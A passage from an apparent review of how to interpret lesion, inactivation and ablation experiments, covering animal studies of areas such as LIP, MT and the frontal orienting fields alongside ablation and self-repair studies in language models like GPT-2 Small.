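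So the deficit under muscimol was real, but it would have been wrong to conclude that Nif generates the song. Silencing Nif had an off-target effect, disrupting a function of HVC that doesn't depend on information from Nif. The evidence for an off-target effect is weaker in the rats, because nobody recorded from the structures downstream of motor cortex. Another circuit might have taken over after the lesion, although it would have had to reproduce each rat's own movements without practice. Rats do, however, need motor cortex to learn the movements.

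### Disturbances in neighbouring tissue

Off-target effects can also occur within the targeted brain area. In *Heterogeneous side effects of cortical inactivation in behaving animals*, Andrei, Debes and colleagues (2021) used light to suppress excitatory neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of two monkeys while the animals tried to detect striped patterns of varying contrast. Firing fell by about 25% at the site of the light. The researchers also recorded 214 units (single neurons or small groups) about 300 micrometres away whose activity changed when the light was on.

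Only 42.5% of these units were suppressed at every contrast. Another 28.5% fired more to faint patterns and less to strong ones, 20.1% did the reverse, and 8.9% fired more at every contrast. Stray light is an unlikely cause, because these units' firing didn't change when the screen was blank, and the suppressed ones responded about 60 milliseconds later than neurons at the site of the light. In a simple model, all four kinds of response arose from differences in how strongly the stimulus drove each neuron's local inputs.

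These side effects were related to behaviour. In the 10 sessions where most of the distant units were suppressed, the monkeys reported a very faint pattern on 9.3% of trials with the light and 19.5% without it. In the other 11 sessions, where the distant units' responses were mixed, the light had no consistent effect on detection. The researchers couldn't choose which kind of session they got, so this is a correlation, and the target was far from silent. Still, the effect of the same inactivation on behaviour varied with the response of the distant units, which an experimenter recording only at the target would have missed.

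### Permissive and instructive roles

Otchy and colleagues described their findings using a distinction from genetics. An area is permissive for a behaviour if the behaviour stops when the area's activity is suddenly lost, even though the area supplies no essential information for it. An area is instructive if it contributes information or computation that the system can't get elsewhere. On this account, Nif is permissive for singing a learned song, though it may still be instructive for something else, such as learning the song from a tutor.

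Comparing a lesion with temporary silencing doesn't always show which role an area has. An animal that recovers after a lesion may never have needed the area's information, or it may have found another source. Lesions also have off-target effects. In *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* (2025), Quintana, Bounds and colleagues destroyed V1 in mice. The animals became much worse at detecting faint patterns, then mostly recovered over a week. Many neurons had also died in the part of the thalamus that sends visual signals to V1, so the remaining deficit could have come from the loss of V1 or of those neurons.

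The team therefore silenced V1 with light in three stages, using the same 13 mice throughout:

1. They turned the light on during a third of the trials, and the mice did much worse on those trials.
2. They left it on for whole sessions of about an hour, six days in a row. By the first full day, the mice performed about as well as they had on trials without light.
3. They went back to silencing V1 on a third of the trials, and the deficit returned on the first day.

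If V1 had only been keeping a downstream area excitable, and that area had adjusted to working without V1, brief silencing in the third stage should have had little effect on performance. If the adjustment had instead worn off overnight, while V1 was active, the mice should have started each second-stage session badly and improved during it, but they didn't. Quintana and colleagues conclude that V1 is instructive, meaning that mice normally use it to detect patterns but can switch to another source.

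This is good evidence against a slow adjustment downstream. It is less clear that the mice switched to a different area, because prolonged light reduced V1's average firing by 76% and the mice may have learned to use the activity that remained. The result also fits the original definition of instructive only loosely, because the information V1 supplies may also be available from another area, even if the mice normally rely on V1.

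### Finding the step that failed

Even if a deficit comes from losing what the target normally contributes, it may not show which step of the task was impaired. A rat that chooses badly may have heard the evidence poorly, forgotten it, or reached the right decision and failed to act on it. Erlich, Brunton and colleagues (2015), in *Distinct effects of prefrontal and parietal cortex inactivations*, tried to distinguish these possibilities by fitting a model to the errors.

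The rats heard random clicks from a left and a right speaker for up to a second, then had to poke their nose into a port on the side that had played more. Neurons in the frontal orienting fields (FOF) increase their firing during the clicks, and do so faster when the evidence is stronger, which suggested that the FOF might accumulate evidence. A low dose of muscimol in the FOF on both sides of the brain reduced accuracy by about 10%. The drug had no effect on trials where a light marked the correct port, so the rats could still make the movement.

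The model tracks a running total a, which each right click raises and each left click lowers. In simplified form:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = \lambda a + R(t) - L(t) + \text{noise}$$

R(t) and L(t) are the clicks from each side, and λ determines how much old evidence contributes to the total. At λ = 0, old evidence contributes in full. If λ is negative, the total leaks over time, so early clicks count for less than later ones. Other parameters include the lapse rate, which is the fraction of trials on which the rat ignores the clicks and guesses.

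Without the drug, the rats used clicks from the whole sound. With the FOF silenced, λ fell to about −4.1 per second, so a click half a second before the end counted about an eighth as much as one at the end. The lapse rate barely changed. The rats did nearly as well as usual on sounds shorter than a quarter of a second and worse on longer ones, as expected from a leak.

The result fits two explanations equally well. The FOF could accumulate the evidence itself, or it could pass the result from an accumulator elsewhere to the movement system. In the second case, choices made without the FOF would depend on some other route with a shorter memory.

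To distinguish between these explanations, the team silenced the FOF on one side only. The rats became strongly biased toward the silenced side and performed at chance even on the easiest trials where the other side was correct. The researchers then tested which single change to the model best reproduced the rats' choices on 3,836 trials. Higher log-likelihoods (closer to zero) mean a better fit.

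| Change to the model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Some finished decisions flip to the other side | −1963.1 |
| Clicks from one side count for less | −2013.1 |
| A constant shifts the accumulated total | −2217.4 |
| Clicks from one side are noisier | −2272.7 |

In the best model, silencing the FOF on one side flips about half of the decisions that favour the opposite side. This model's log-likelihood was 50 units higher than the next model's, which is a very large lead because each unit multiplies the likelihood by about 2.7. If silencing flips finished decisions, it should do equal damage on easy and hard trials, whereas shifting the total should rarely change the choice when the evidence is overwhelming. When the researchers added very easy trials, with rapid clicks from one speaker only, the bias was just as strong.

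Erlich and colleagues therefore place the FOF after the accumulator, in the pathway from evidence to movement. Separate experiments by the same laboratory support this placement, because briefly silencing the FOF early in the sound had no effect on choices. Erlich and colleagues acknowledge that silencing one side may create an imbalance strong enough to hide a subtler role in accumulation. Their comparison also ranks only the explanations they thought to include.

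Later work has looked for the accumulator elsewhere. *Causal contribution and dynamical encoding in the striatum during evidence accumulation* reports that rats need the front upper part of the striatum to do the clicks task normally. In mice, *Multiple timescales of sensory-evidence accumulation across the dorsal cortex* reports that silencing different cortical areas weakened the influence of evidence over different timescales. If accumulation is spread over several areas, it may be a mistake to look for a single area that does it.

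### Radios, microprocessors and the naming of functions

In a 1961 essay, the psychologist Richard Gregory pointed out that removing any of several resistors from a radio can make it howl. The howl shows how the rest of the radio behaves without the resistor, not that the resistor's function is to suppress howling. An engineer has to know how the circuit works to explain what the resistor contributes.

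In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this argument on a system that people already understand. They used a simulation of all 3,510 transistors in the MOS 6502, a chip used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. They then disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

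Roughly 1,560 of the removals made no difference, and about as many stopped all three games. The rest affected only some games, and a few transistors were necessary for just one. Those transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game's program needs and the others don't. If removing a transistor stopped only Donkey Kong, by the usual logic it would be a Donkey Kong transistor, but that would misidentify its function even though the deficit was measured correctly.

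Neuroscientists usually silence thousands of neurons at once, and brains tolerate damage better than chips do, so these proportions are a poor guide to what a lesion study would find. But researchers studying brains can make the same mistake of naming a component after the behaviour its loss disrupts. Three games are a tiny sample of what the chip can run, and a component that looks specific to one of three behaviours may contribute to hundreds of others. Testing more behaviours would expose some false labels, but it wouldn't show that the transistor is part of an adder.

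Sometimes a deficit can't be attributed to any single component. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a language model write like a person with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. The search found such a set in 54 of 66 combinations of model, task and type of aphasia. For a median of 83% of the heads in a set, restoring one head while the others stayed removed eliminated the aphasia-like pattern, but this rarely returned the model to normal. A classifier labelled 80% of the resulting answers as scrambled text unlike human aphasia and only 13% as healthy speech. Each head's effect depended on which others were missing, so the aphasia-like pattern can't be explained by the loss of one head's function.

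### Double dissociation

If a lesion impairs one task and spares another, the impaired task may simply be harder. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber argued in 1955 for a stronger test, which he called double dissociation. One lesion must impair the first task more than the second, and a different lesion must do the reverse. In the textbook example, people with Broca's aphasia struggle to produce speech but understand it fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense and understand speech poorly. Difficulty alone can't explain both patterns, because the harder task should be more impaired after either lesion.

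A double dissociation between two tasks does not establish that they rely on separate modules. Suppose two components, A and B, both equal 1 in the intact system and both contribute to both tasks. Task 1 succeeds if 2A + B is at least 2, and task 2 succeeds if A + 2B is at least 2. Removing A, by setting it to 0, leaves totals of 1 for task 1 and 2 for task 2, so only task 1 fails. Removing B instead leaves totals of 2 and 1, so only task 2 fails.

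David Plaut's *Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (1995) showed something similar in a trained network. The network pronounced written words by way of their meanings, and it had no separate parts for concrete words like "table" and abstract words like "truth". Damage to the connections leading from spelling to meaning mostly impaired abstract words. Severe damage to a set of connections that cleaned up imprecise meanings mostly impaired concrete words, which had more features of meaning in this network and so benefited more from the clean-up. The two sets of connections had different functions, but neither was dedicated to one type of word. Plaut also found that equally severe lesions in the same place could have quite different effects, which is a problem for theories based on single patients.

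One half of a double dissociation may be much weaker than the other. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for neurons selective for Chinese or English in 17 language models. Ablating the Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model. Ablating the English-selective neurons clearly hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. Adding the two halves together gives a positive result in all 17 models, but a large effect in one direction can produce a positive total by itself. Scoring the neurons' importance with a different method also reversed the asymmetry between the languages.

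### Language-selective units

Neuroscientists find the human language network by comparing people's brain activity when they read sentences with their activity when they read lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied the same comparison to language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, then ranked its units (the individual numbers in each layer's output) by how reliably they were more active for sentences. In ten models, they ablated the top-ranked units and, as a control, the same number of units drawn at random from the rest.

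Ablating only 0.125% of a model's units, chosen for their language selectivity, impaired performance on three language benchmarks. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, that is about 164 of 131,072 units. The effect size was 0.8 standard deviations, compared with 0.1 for ablating random units. With 1% of units ablated, models could no longer complete "The quick brown fox", and one mostly repeated the word "fool". After random ablation, four of the five models shown still completed the phrase correctly, and the fifth replaced the dog with a lamb.

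The random control rules out the simplest alternative, that losing this many units anywhere would break the model. The control doesn't show that the chosen units matter because they process language, since they could differ from random units in other ways. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, suggest one such difference. A few units in most language models have values up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and even rounding those values can severely harm performance. If the ranking picked out such units, setting them to zero would push the model's activity outside its normal distribution and damage the model even if they had no special role in language.

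This objection is serious but may overstate the risk. AlKhamissi and colleagues ranked units with a t-statistic, which divides the difference between conditions by its variability, so large activations alone wouldn't put a unit at the top. Units with very large activations could still rank highly if they responded differently to sentences than to the other condition. Random units matched for typical activation size would be a better control.

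The comparison also can't establish that the units are specific to language. A person with severe aphasia may still be able to do arithmetic, which is part of the evidence that the human language network is separate from reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their ablated models can't do any task given in words. A language model gets every task in words, so the ablation can't show a similar dissociation, in which language is lost but another ability is spared.

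The method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues found convincing units selective for difficult arithmetic in only three of ten models, and for reasoning about other people's beliefs in only four. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on 16 models and added a second control, the units least active for the task. Removing the most selective units was not significantly worse than both controls on any benchmark. On a mathematics benchmark, removing the least active units did the most damage. Removing the arithmetic units also hurt social reasoning more than removing the social units did. Random controls alone would not have revealed the damage from removing units that were supposed to be irrelevant.

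In a later study, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used a stricter design and got clearer results. They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the answer instead of by how active they were, separately for each of 46 tasks in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They then ablated the top 0.1% for one task and tested the model on all the others. They replaced the neurons' activity with values from a similar prompt that had a different answer, which keeps individual values close to normal. The table shows the average loss of accuracy.

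| Neurons chosen for | Loss on other tasks of the same type | Loss on tasks of other types |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Here each set of neurons serves as a control for the others. Every set matters for some task, so general fragility can't easily explain why ablating a set mainly impairs related tasks. The models also kept most of their reasoning ability after losing the language neurons, unlike the models in the earlier study. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, so the choice of replacement value doesn't explain the pattern.

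Tasks of the same type also share vocabulary, so the neurons might reflect a topic rather than a kind of reasoning. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, an older model that represents the meanings of the words but can't do the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the whole pattern.

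As Plaut's network showed, though, these dissociations don't require separate modules. Even for two tasks of the same type, the top neurons overlapped by only 12.9% on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks of different types. Hanna and colleagues found a weaker contrast when they compared whole circuits in five smaller models. The median overlap was 0.15 between two grammar or word-meaning tasks and 0.11 between one of those and a task involving reasoning or factual knowledge. They found no single language circuit, although circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than reasoning or factual tasks. The two studies differ in model size and in whether they compared neurons or connections, and either difference could explain why Hanna and colleagues found a weaker contrast.

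## What does it show when silencing a component changes nothing?

If performance stays the same after researchers silence a component, silencing it had no detectable total effect on that task under those conditions. The component may have nothing to do with the task, but several other explanations fit the same result. Neuroscientists have debated these explanations most thoroughly for LIP, the parietal area whose activity resembles accumulated evidence when monkeys judge moving dots.

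### Silencing LIP and MT

*Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) compared LIP with the motion area MT in two monkeys. The monkeys watched a patch of drifting and flickering elements for about a second, then looked at one of two targets to report the overall direction of motion. The recordings alone suggested that LIP was the more important area. Its neurons' firing ramped up or down at a rate that depended on the strength of the motion, and their average choice probability was 0.70, compared with 0.54 in MT.

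The team then injected muscimol into one area at a time, on one side of the brain, at the sites where they had previously found the most neurons with typical responses. They measured sensitivity as the slope of the curve relating motion strength to the monkey's choices. Silencing MT cut sensitivity by 68.5% over six sessions. Silencing LIP cut it by 3.7% over 21 sessions, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.16), and produced no detectable bias toward either target.

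Katz and colleagues checked this null result in several ways. In every session, they used electrodes a millimetre from the injection to confirm that neurons had gone quiet, and on some days they found the same with a second set 2 or 3 millimetres away. They estimated that the drug silenced a sphere at least 2.5 millimetres in radius. The MT sessions showed that the task could reveal a deficit. In those sessions, performance recovered when the researchers moved the pattern out of the affected part of the visual field, so the deficit was not due to drowsiness from the drug.

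They also needed a positive control, a test known to be sensitive to the removal, to show that silencing LIP affected behaviour at all. They used a free-choice task in which two targets flashed briefly and the monkey later looked toward the remembered location of either one. Each hemisphere's LIP mainly represents the opposite side of visual space. When LIP was silenced in one hemisphere, the monkeys chose the target on the opposite side 8.9% less often on average, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

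Other checks addressed ways the monkeys might have coped:

- They might have relied more on late motion, as the rats did when researchers silenced the FOF. The motion came in seven pulses of varying strength, and silencing LIP didn't shift the monkeys' reliance toward early or late pulses.
- The other hemisphere might have taken over. The team ran six more sessions with both targets on the side that the silenced LIP represents, and again found no clear deficit.
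- Performance might have dropped and then recovered. Running averages over 40 trials showed no such pattern, even in 13 sessions where the monkeys worked while the drug was going in.

Rats show a similar pattern. *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions* reports that silencing rodents' posterior parietal cortex changed free choices but not perceptual judgements. Katz and colleagues concluded that LIP's decision signals do not appear critical for computing perceptual decisions and might come from feedback or long training. They left open the possibility that LIP contributes but other areas can do the same work.

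### A different task

In the main experiment, one of the answer targets lay in the part of the visual field that the silenced neurons represented, while the motion appeared elsewhere. Katz and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet silenced LIP with the motion in that part of the visual field. LIP might help a monkey evaluate what it sees even if the monkey doesn't need LIP to choose where to look.

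Yang Zhou and David Freedman (2019) tested LIP's role in evaluating visual stimuli. UChicago Medicine's *Area of brain associated with spatial awareness and planning actions* describes how their monkeys saw dots moving in one direction or its opposite and answered by looking at a green or a red spot, so the answer was a colour rather than a direction. The monkeys judged the patterns worse while a drug silenced LIP and recovered when it wore off. The same neurons' activity, recorded after recovery, correlated strongly with the monkeys' judgements.

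Freedman explains the 2016 result by saying that it concerned the planning of an eye movement, whereas LIP contributes more to interpreting the image. If so, both findings can be correct. But the deficit doesn't establish that LIP accumulates evidence, because a monkey that attends poorly to part of the visual field will also judge patterns there poorly. It does show that a null result on one task can't rule out a role in a closely related one.

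### A larger injection and the first hundred trials

Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022), in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, kept the original kind of task but changed how much of LIP they silenced and when they looked for an effect. They first mapped where each monkey's LIP contained neurons that stay active while the animal plans an eye movement, which are thought to take part in the decision. The region extended 6 to 10 millimetres from front to back, so one injection that silenced a sphere 5 millimetres across (2.5 millimetres in radius) would have missed part of it. The team silenced about 1.5 times the volume silenced in earlier studies, still on one side only.

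Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. Three received muscimol and the fourth a chemogenetic drug. In their first session with LIP silenced, all four chose the target opposite the silenced side less often over the first 100 trials. In sessions with a clear early bias, the monkeys were at first correct on only about 60% of trials when that target was the right answer, compared with 80 to 100% when the other target was.

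The bias then faded over a few hundred trials and had almost disappeared by trial 500. It also shrank from one session to the next in the three monkeys that received muscimol. The fourth monkey showed no such trend, but the researchers had varied its dose, which strongly affected the size of the bias and could have hidden one.

Recordings showed that the tissue stayed silent throughout, so the drug hadn't worn off. At the end of the session, the researchers also offered two of the monkeys a treat on each side, and the animals still strongly preferred the one on the same side as the silenced LIP. The monkeys had therefore recovered on the decision task but not from every effect of the inactivation. This is good evidence of compensation, though the experiment doesn't identify its source. It could have been LIP neurons outside the silenced region, LIP in the other hemisphere, or frontal areas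 with similar activity.

### What each side can still maintain

Jeurissen and colleagues have a strong case that intact monkeys use LIP when they make these choices, because silencing it changed choices in four animals, on two tasks and with two methods. They also cite an experiment in which cooling posterior parietal cortex, including LIP, produced striking biases, and an earlier study in which electrically stimulating LIP biased monkeys toward one answer. Katz and colleagues object that stimulation also activates areas connected to LIP, but this objection doesn't apply in the same way to silencing with muscimol.

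It is less certain that the larger volume explains the difference between the studies, since neither team compared small and large injections in the same animals. Katz and colleagues found no relationship between the amount of muscimol and its effect, but their doses ranged only from 40 to 80 micrograms, too narrow a range to show what silencing the whole region would do. It is harder to explain why they found no temporary bias. Jeurissen and colleagues suggest that silencing fewer of the relevant neurons produced a weaker effect, and that neurons around the edge compensated faster. They also suggest that the more conspicuous moving elements in the 2016 display may have discouraged monkeys from adding up evidence over time.

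Katz and colleagues can still argue that monkeys can judge motion without the silenced part of LIP, and that choice probability poorly predicted which area's loss would do more harm. The 2022 result also does not show that LIP accumulates evidence. The main effect of silencing was a bias against one side, and silencing LIP produces a similar bias in free choices, where there is no evidence to accumulate. The effects on sensitivity varied between monkeys.

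Jeurissen and colleagues reply that a bias is to be expected, because the intact LIP on the other side represents evidence for both answers, so weakening one side creates an imbalance instead of destroying the evidence. They also found that the bias on the decision task faded while the preference for treats on one side remained, which suggests that the two aren't simply the same problem. But a monkey loses juice for errors on the decision task and loses little by always taking the treat on one side, so it may have learned to correct a general neglect only on the decision task.

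An experiment that silenced LIP in both hemispheres at once, briefly and on randomly chosen trials, would help separate these accounts. Silencing both sides should reduce the imbalance, and unpredictable trials would give the monkey less chance to adapt. If evidence accumulates in LIP, sensitivity should fall.

*A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* later approached the question indirectly, by silencing part of the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps control eye movements, while recording from LIP. LIP activity built up for longer and reached about 26 spikes per second, instead of 21, before the monkey committed to a choice. This suggests that a mechanism downstream of LIP ends the decision when the build-up reaches a threshold, which fits the view that the brain uses LIP's signal. But the experiment didn't silence LIP itself, so it can't show that LIP is necessary.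 Salinas and co-workers, by contrast, use recordings to challenge the idea that LIP accumulates evidence, and cite the null inactivation results in support. The 2025 study *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions* accepts Freedman's evidence that LIP has a causal role in evaluating what the monkey sees. There is now decent evidence that LIP influences such decisions, but its specific contribution is still disputed.

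### Redundancy and joint removal

Compensation involves some change in the rest of the system. With redundancy, nothing needs to change, because another component is already doing enough. Suppose components A and B both copy an input x, and the output Y is 1 if A or B is 1. For x = 1, the possible removals give:

| Component set to 0 | A | B | Y | Change in Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
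| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

If either of two components can produce an output without the other, removing them one at a time will have no effect. A researcher who did only that might dismiss both, even though removing both together would eliminate the output.

A deficit after joint removal isn't enough to establish redundancy, because two small independent effects also add up. The useful quantity is the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

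$$I = E_{AB} - (E_A + E_B)$$

In the table, I = −1 − (0 + 0) = −1, so removing both components reduces Y by more than the two single removals combined. If Y were A + B, removing either one would change Y by −1 and removing both would change it by −2, so the interaction would be zero. If Y required both A and B to be 1, removing either or both would reduce Y from 1 to 0, and the interaction would be +1.

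Testing every combination of components quickly becomes impractical. A system with 100 components has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and if any one of three components can support the behaviour alone, silencing two of them will change nothing. Researchers therefore need a reason to test particular combinations, such as similar activity or connections to the same target.

Eye movement control is the classic example in the brain. The frontal eye field, an area of the frontal cortex, and the superior colliculus both connect directly to the brainstem circuits that move the eyes, and electrically stimulating either one makes a monkey's eyes jump to a new position. In *Effects of frontal eye field and superior colliculus ablations on eye movements*, Schiller, True and Conway (1979) found that destroying either area alone caused only subtle deficits, while destroying both abolished control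 of these jumps.

*The Neural Control of Visually Guided Eye Movements* describes one of the tests, in which monkeys picked pieces of apple out of slots in a board. Monkeys that had lost only one of the two structures, on both sides of the brain, still looked at the pieces fairly normally. Monkeys that had completely lost both structures made practically no eye movements toward the pieces. They still picked out the apple and ate it, so they could see it and wanted it.

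These experiments used permanent lesions, and the deficits after single lesions were partly temporary. *Saccade-related activity in the prefrontal cortex* notes that monkeys without a frontal eye field at first neglected the opposite side of space and made fewer eye movements toward it. Bell and Bultitude describe a later experiment that silenced the colliculus with lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and then stimulated the frontal eye field. Stimulation should still have worked if the two pathways were fully independent, but in about half the cases it no longer moved the eyes, and in the rest the endpoints of the movements were unusually erratic. Bell and Bultitude conclude that either pathway can compensate for losing the other, but only after a delay.

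That conclusion is reasonable, but suddenly silencing the colliculus could also have disturbed the brainstem, much as silencing Nif disturbed HVC in the zebra finches. Either way, the single lesions show only that a monkey can eventually manage with one pathway. They don't show that the intact brain has a complete backup ready to use.

The evidence for a ready backup is better in mouse premotor cortex, which stays active while an animal holds a planned movement in mind. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016), in *Robust neuronal dynamics in premotor cortex during motor planning*, used light to silence much of this area in one hemisphere. The network quickly restored the pattern of activity specific to the coming movement, but it didn't do so when they silenced the area in both hemispheres. After they cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that connects the hemispheres, each side could still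 maintain its activity on its own. So both hemispheres maintain the planning activity, and the undisturbed one can correct the other through the connection between them.

Brief silencing can also show when a component has no equal partner. *Superior colliculus bidirectionally modulates choice activity in frontal cortex* explains that if several areas hold a choice independently, the others should quickly restore any one of them after a brief disturbance. If one area determines the choice in the rest, disturbing it should bias the whole network long after the silencing ends. The study found that disturbing the mouse colliculus could have this lasting effect on choice activity in frontal cortex.

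Redundancy can also exist during only part of a task. In Morandell and Huber (2017), *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action*, mice felt a vibration in a paw, waited a second, then pushed or pulled a joystick depending on the vibration's frequency. Two areas of motor cortex control the forelimb. Silencing either one during the vibration led to more wrong choices. During the wait, silencing either one alone had no significant effect (p = 0.13 and p = 0.18), but silencing both had a significant effect (p = 0.025).

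This looks like the OR case in the table, but the evidence is weaker than it appears from the p-values. Silencing each area alone had a small effect in the same direction, and two such effects could add up to a significant one without redundancy. Evidence of redundancy would require a joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects, which is difficult to show with nine mice, only five of which contributed to the joint test.

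### Compensation within a single trial

The recovery after LIP inactivation took hundreds of trials, but compensation can be much faster. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, Fetsch, Odean and colleagues (2018) used light to suppress small clusters of MT neurons that preferred the same direction of motion. The light came on during a random half of trials and was effective for at most half a millimetre from the fibre tip. During the task it reduced firing at the recording site by about a third on average, though the reduction varied a lot.

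On trials where firing fell by more than about 45%, the two monkeys were less likely to choose the neurons' preferred direction. The bias was equivalent to changing the share of dots moving together by 2.1 percentage points. Weaker suppression had no clear effect. The bias faded over tens of minutes within each session.

More surprisingly, the light had little effect when the motion lasted longer than 350 milliseconds, even though the light stayed on throughout. In a simple accumulator model, the bias should become more obvious on longer trials, at least until the monkey commits to an answer. If suppression removes a fixed amount of evidence at each moment, the total loss grows in proportion to time, while random noise in the total grows only with the square root of time. Fetsch and colleagues suggest that the circuits receiving MT's output adjusted within a fraction of a second. Language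 models can also compensate for a missing component within a single run, which is called self-repair.

If the researchers had shown only long stimuli, they might have concluded that these neurons don't matter for judging motion. But muscimol in MT caused a large deficit that remained clear throughout Katz and colleagues' sessions. Whether a system can compensate depends on how much of the useful signal survives. The drug silenced a much larger part of MT, and probably left too few neurons responding to that part of the visual field for the rest of the brain to rely on.

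### Telling the explanations apart

There are six common explanations for a null result, and each calls for a different test.

| Explanation | How to test it |
|---|---|
| Incomplete removal: enough of the component still works | Record throughout the target, and compare small with large removals |
| Insensitive measure: there was an effect but the experiment missed it | Remove something known to impair the same task, avoid trials that are too easy or too hard, and examine early trials and biases as well as average accuracy |
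| The task doesn't need the component | Change what the task requires while keeping the removal the same |
| Redundancy: another component already does enough | Remove the suspected partners together and calculate the interaction |
| Compensation: the rest of the system adjusts | Remove the component briefly and unpredictably, measure from the first trial, and record from other components |
| True irrelevance: the component doesn't contribute | Check that the effect stays close to zero in all the tests above |

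Several explanations can apply at once. In the LIP dispute, Jeurissen and colleagues argue that incomplete removal and compensation worked together, while Freedman argues that the task didn't need what LIP contributes. Incomplete removal is less of a concern in an artificial neural network, but the other explanations still apply.

Unlike the other explanations, true irrelevance cannot be demonstrated by a single test. It becomes more plausible as researchers rule out the alternatives, but other components might still be able to replace the one under study in ways nobody has thought to test.

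Positive controls help, but each addresses only some of the explanations for a null result. In the 2016 study, silencing MT impaired performance on the motion task, which showed that the task could detect a serious loss. Silencing LIP biased free choices, which showed that it affected behaviour. But the injection might still have silenced too few of the neurons involved in judging motion, because free choices might be easier to disturb. The size of the free-choice effect in a session also did not predict the size of any effect on the motion task. The most informative positive control would have been a part of the same task known to depend on the same neurons, but researchers often don't know of one.

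### Which effects a null result rules out

"No significant effect" can describe a precise measurement close to zero or a measurement so noisy that it would have missed a large effect. A confidence interval distinguishes the two by giving the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data:

$$\text{95\% interval} = \text{mean change} \pm t_{\text{crit}} \times \text{standard error}$$

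Katz and colleagues reported a 3.7% drop in sensitivity with a test statistic of −1.4. The test statistic is the mean change divided by its standard error, so the standard error was about 3.7 / 1.4 = 2.6%. The factor t_crit depends on the number of sessions and is 2.09 for 21 sessions, which gives an interval from roughly a 9% drop to a 2% gain. This interval is approximate because the calculation treats the test as if it used the percentage changes directly.

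The data therefore count strongly against an average loss of 20%, but a loss of 5% remains quite possible. The same calculation for MT gives a loss of between about 50% and 87%. The intervals are far apart, so silencing MT clearly had a larger effect than silencing LIP, although the data do not establish that silencing LIP had no effect. Comparing the two p-values alone would not have shown this.

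To claim that an effect is negligible, researchers should decide beforehand how large an effect would matter and then check whether the whole interval falls below that size. If Katz and colleagues had chosen 10%, the effect would count as negligible, but at 5% the result would be inconclusive and they would need more data. The width of the interval shrinks with the square root of the number of sessions, so halving it would take about 84 sessions instead of 21.

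An interval applies only to the quantity the researchers averaged. Suppose silencing an area lowers choices of one target by 20 percentage points at first, and the effect fades steadily to zero over 300 trials. The effect averages nearly 17 points over the first 100 trials but only 7.5 points over a 400-trial session. Averaging over many sessions can shrink the average further, since the animals may also adapt from one day to the next. An interval for average sensitivity does not directly limit how large such an early bias could be.

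The sessions in an experiment may also come from very few animals. More sessions in the same two monkeys would narrow the interval for those two but would show little about how much other monkeys differ. A useful report of a null result therefore gives separate intervals for each animal and for the first trials and the whole session, the amount of tissue silenced, and the size of the effect on the positive control.

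## Why do language models often keep working when a part is removed?

Researchers first described self-repair in GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how it completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, which appears only once. They scored the model by its logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. The difference averaged 3.56, and the correct name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

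### The indirect-object circuit and its backup heads

The circuit they found has 26 attention heads. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, and others use this to turn later heads' attention away from "John". Three name-mover heads (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where the first number is the layer) then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Two negative name-mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, instead lower the logits of the names they attend to.

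To check whether they had missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues simultaneously ablated the three they had found. They replaced each head's output with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which removes the information about who the indirect object is. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

They then searched the damaged model for heads with a direct effect on the answer. Several heads that had contributed little in the intact model were now supplying the correct name. The team kept the eight strongest and named them backup name-mover heads. Four of these attend to names and copy them much as the name movers do, but the rest behave differently. Two, for example, copy both names about equally. The negative heads also contributed to the recovery because they reduced support for the correct name less than before, and head 10.7 even began to increase it.

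Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout had enabled the model to recover within a single run. Dropout randomly sets some activations to zero during training so that a network can't rely too heavily on any one of them.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in their 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained without dropout. Self-repair therefore doesn't require dropout, although dropout may still have contributed to it in GPT-2 Small.

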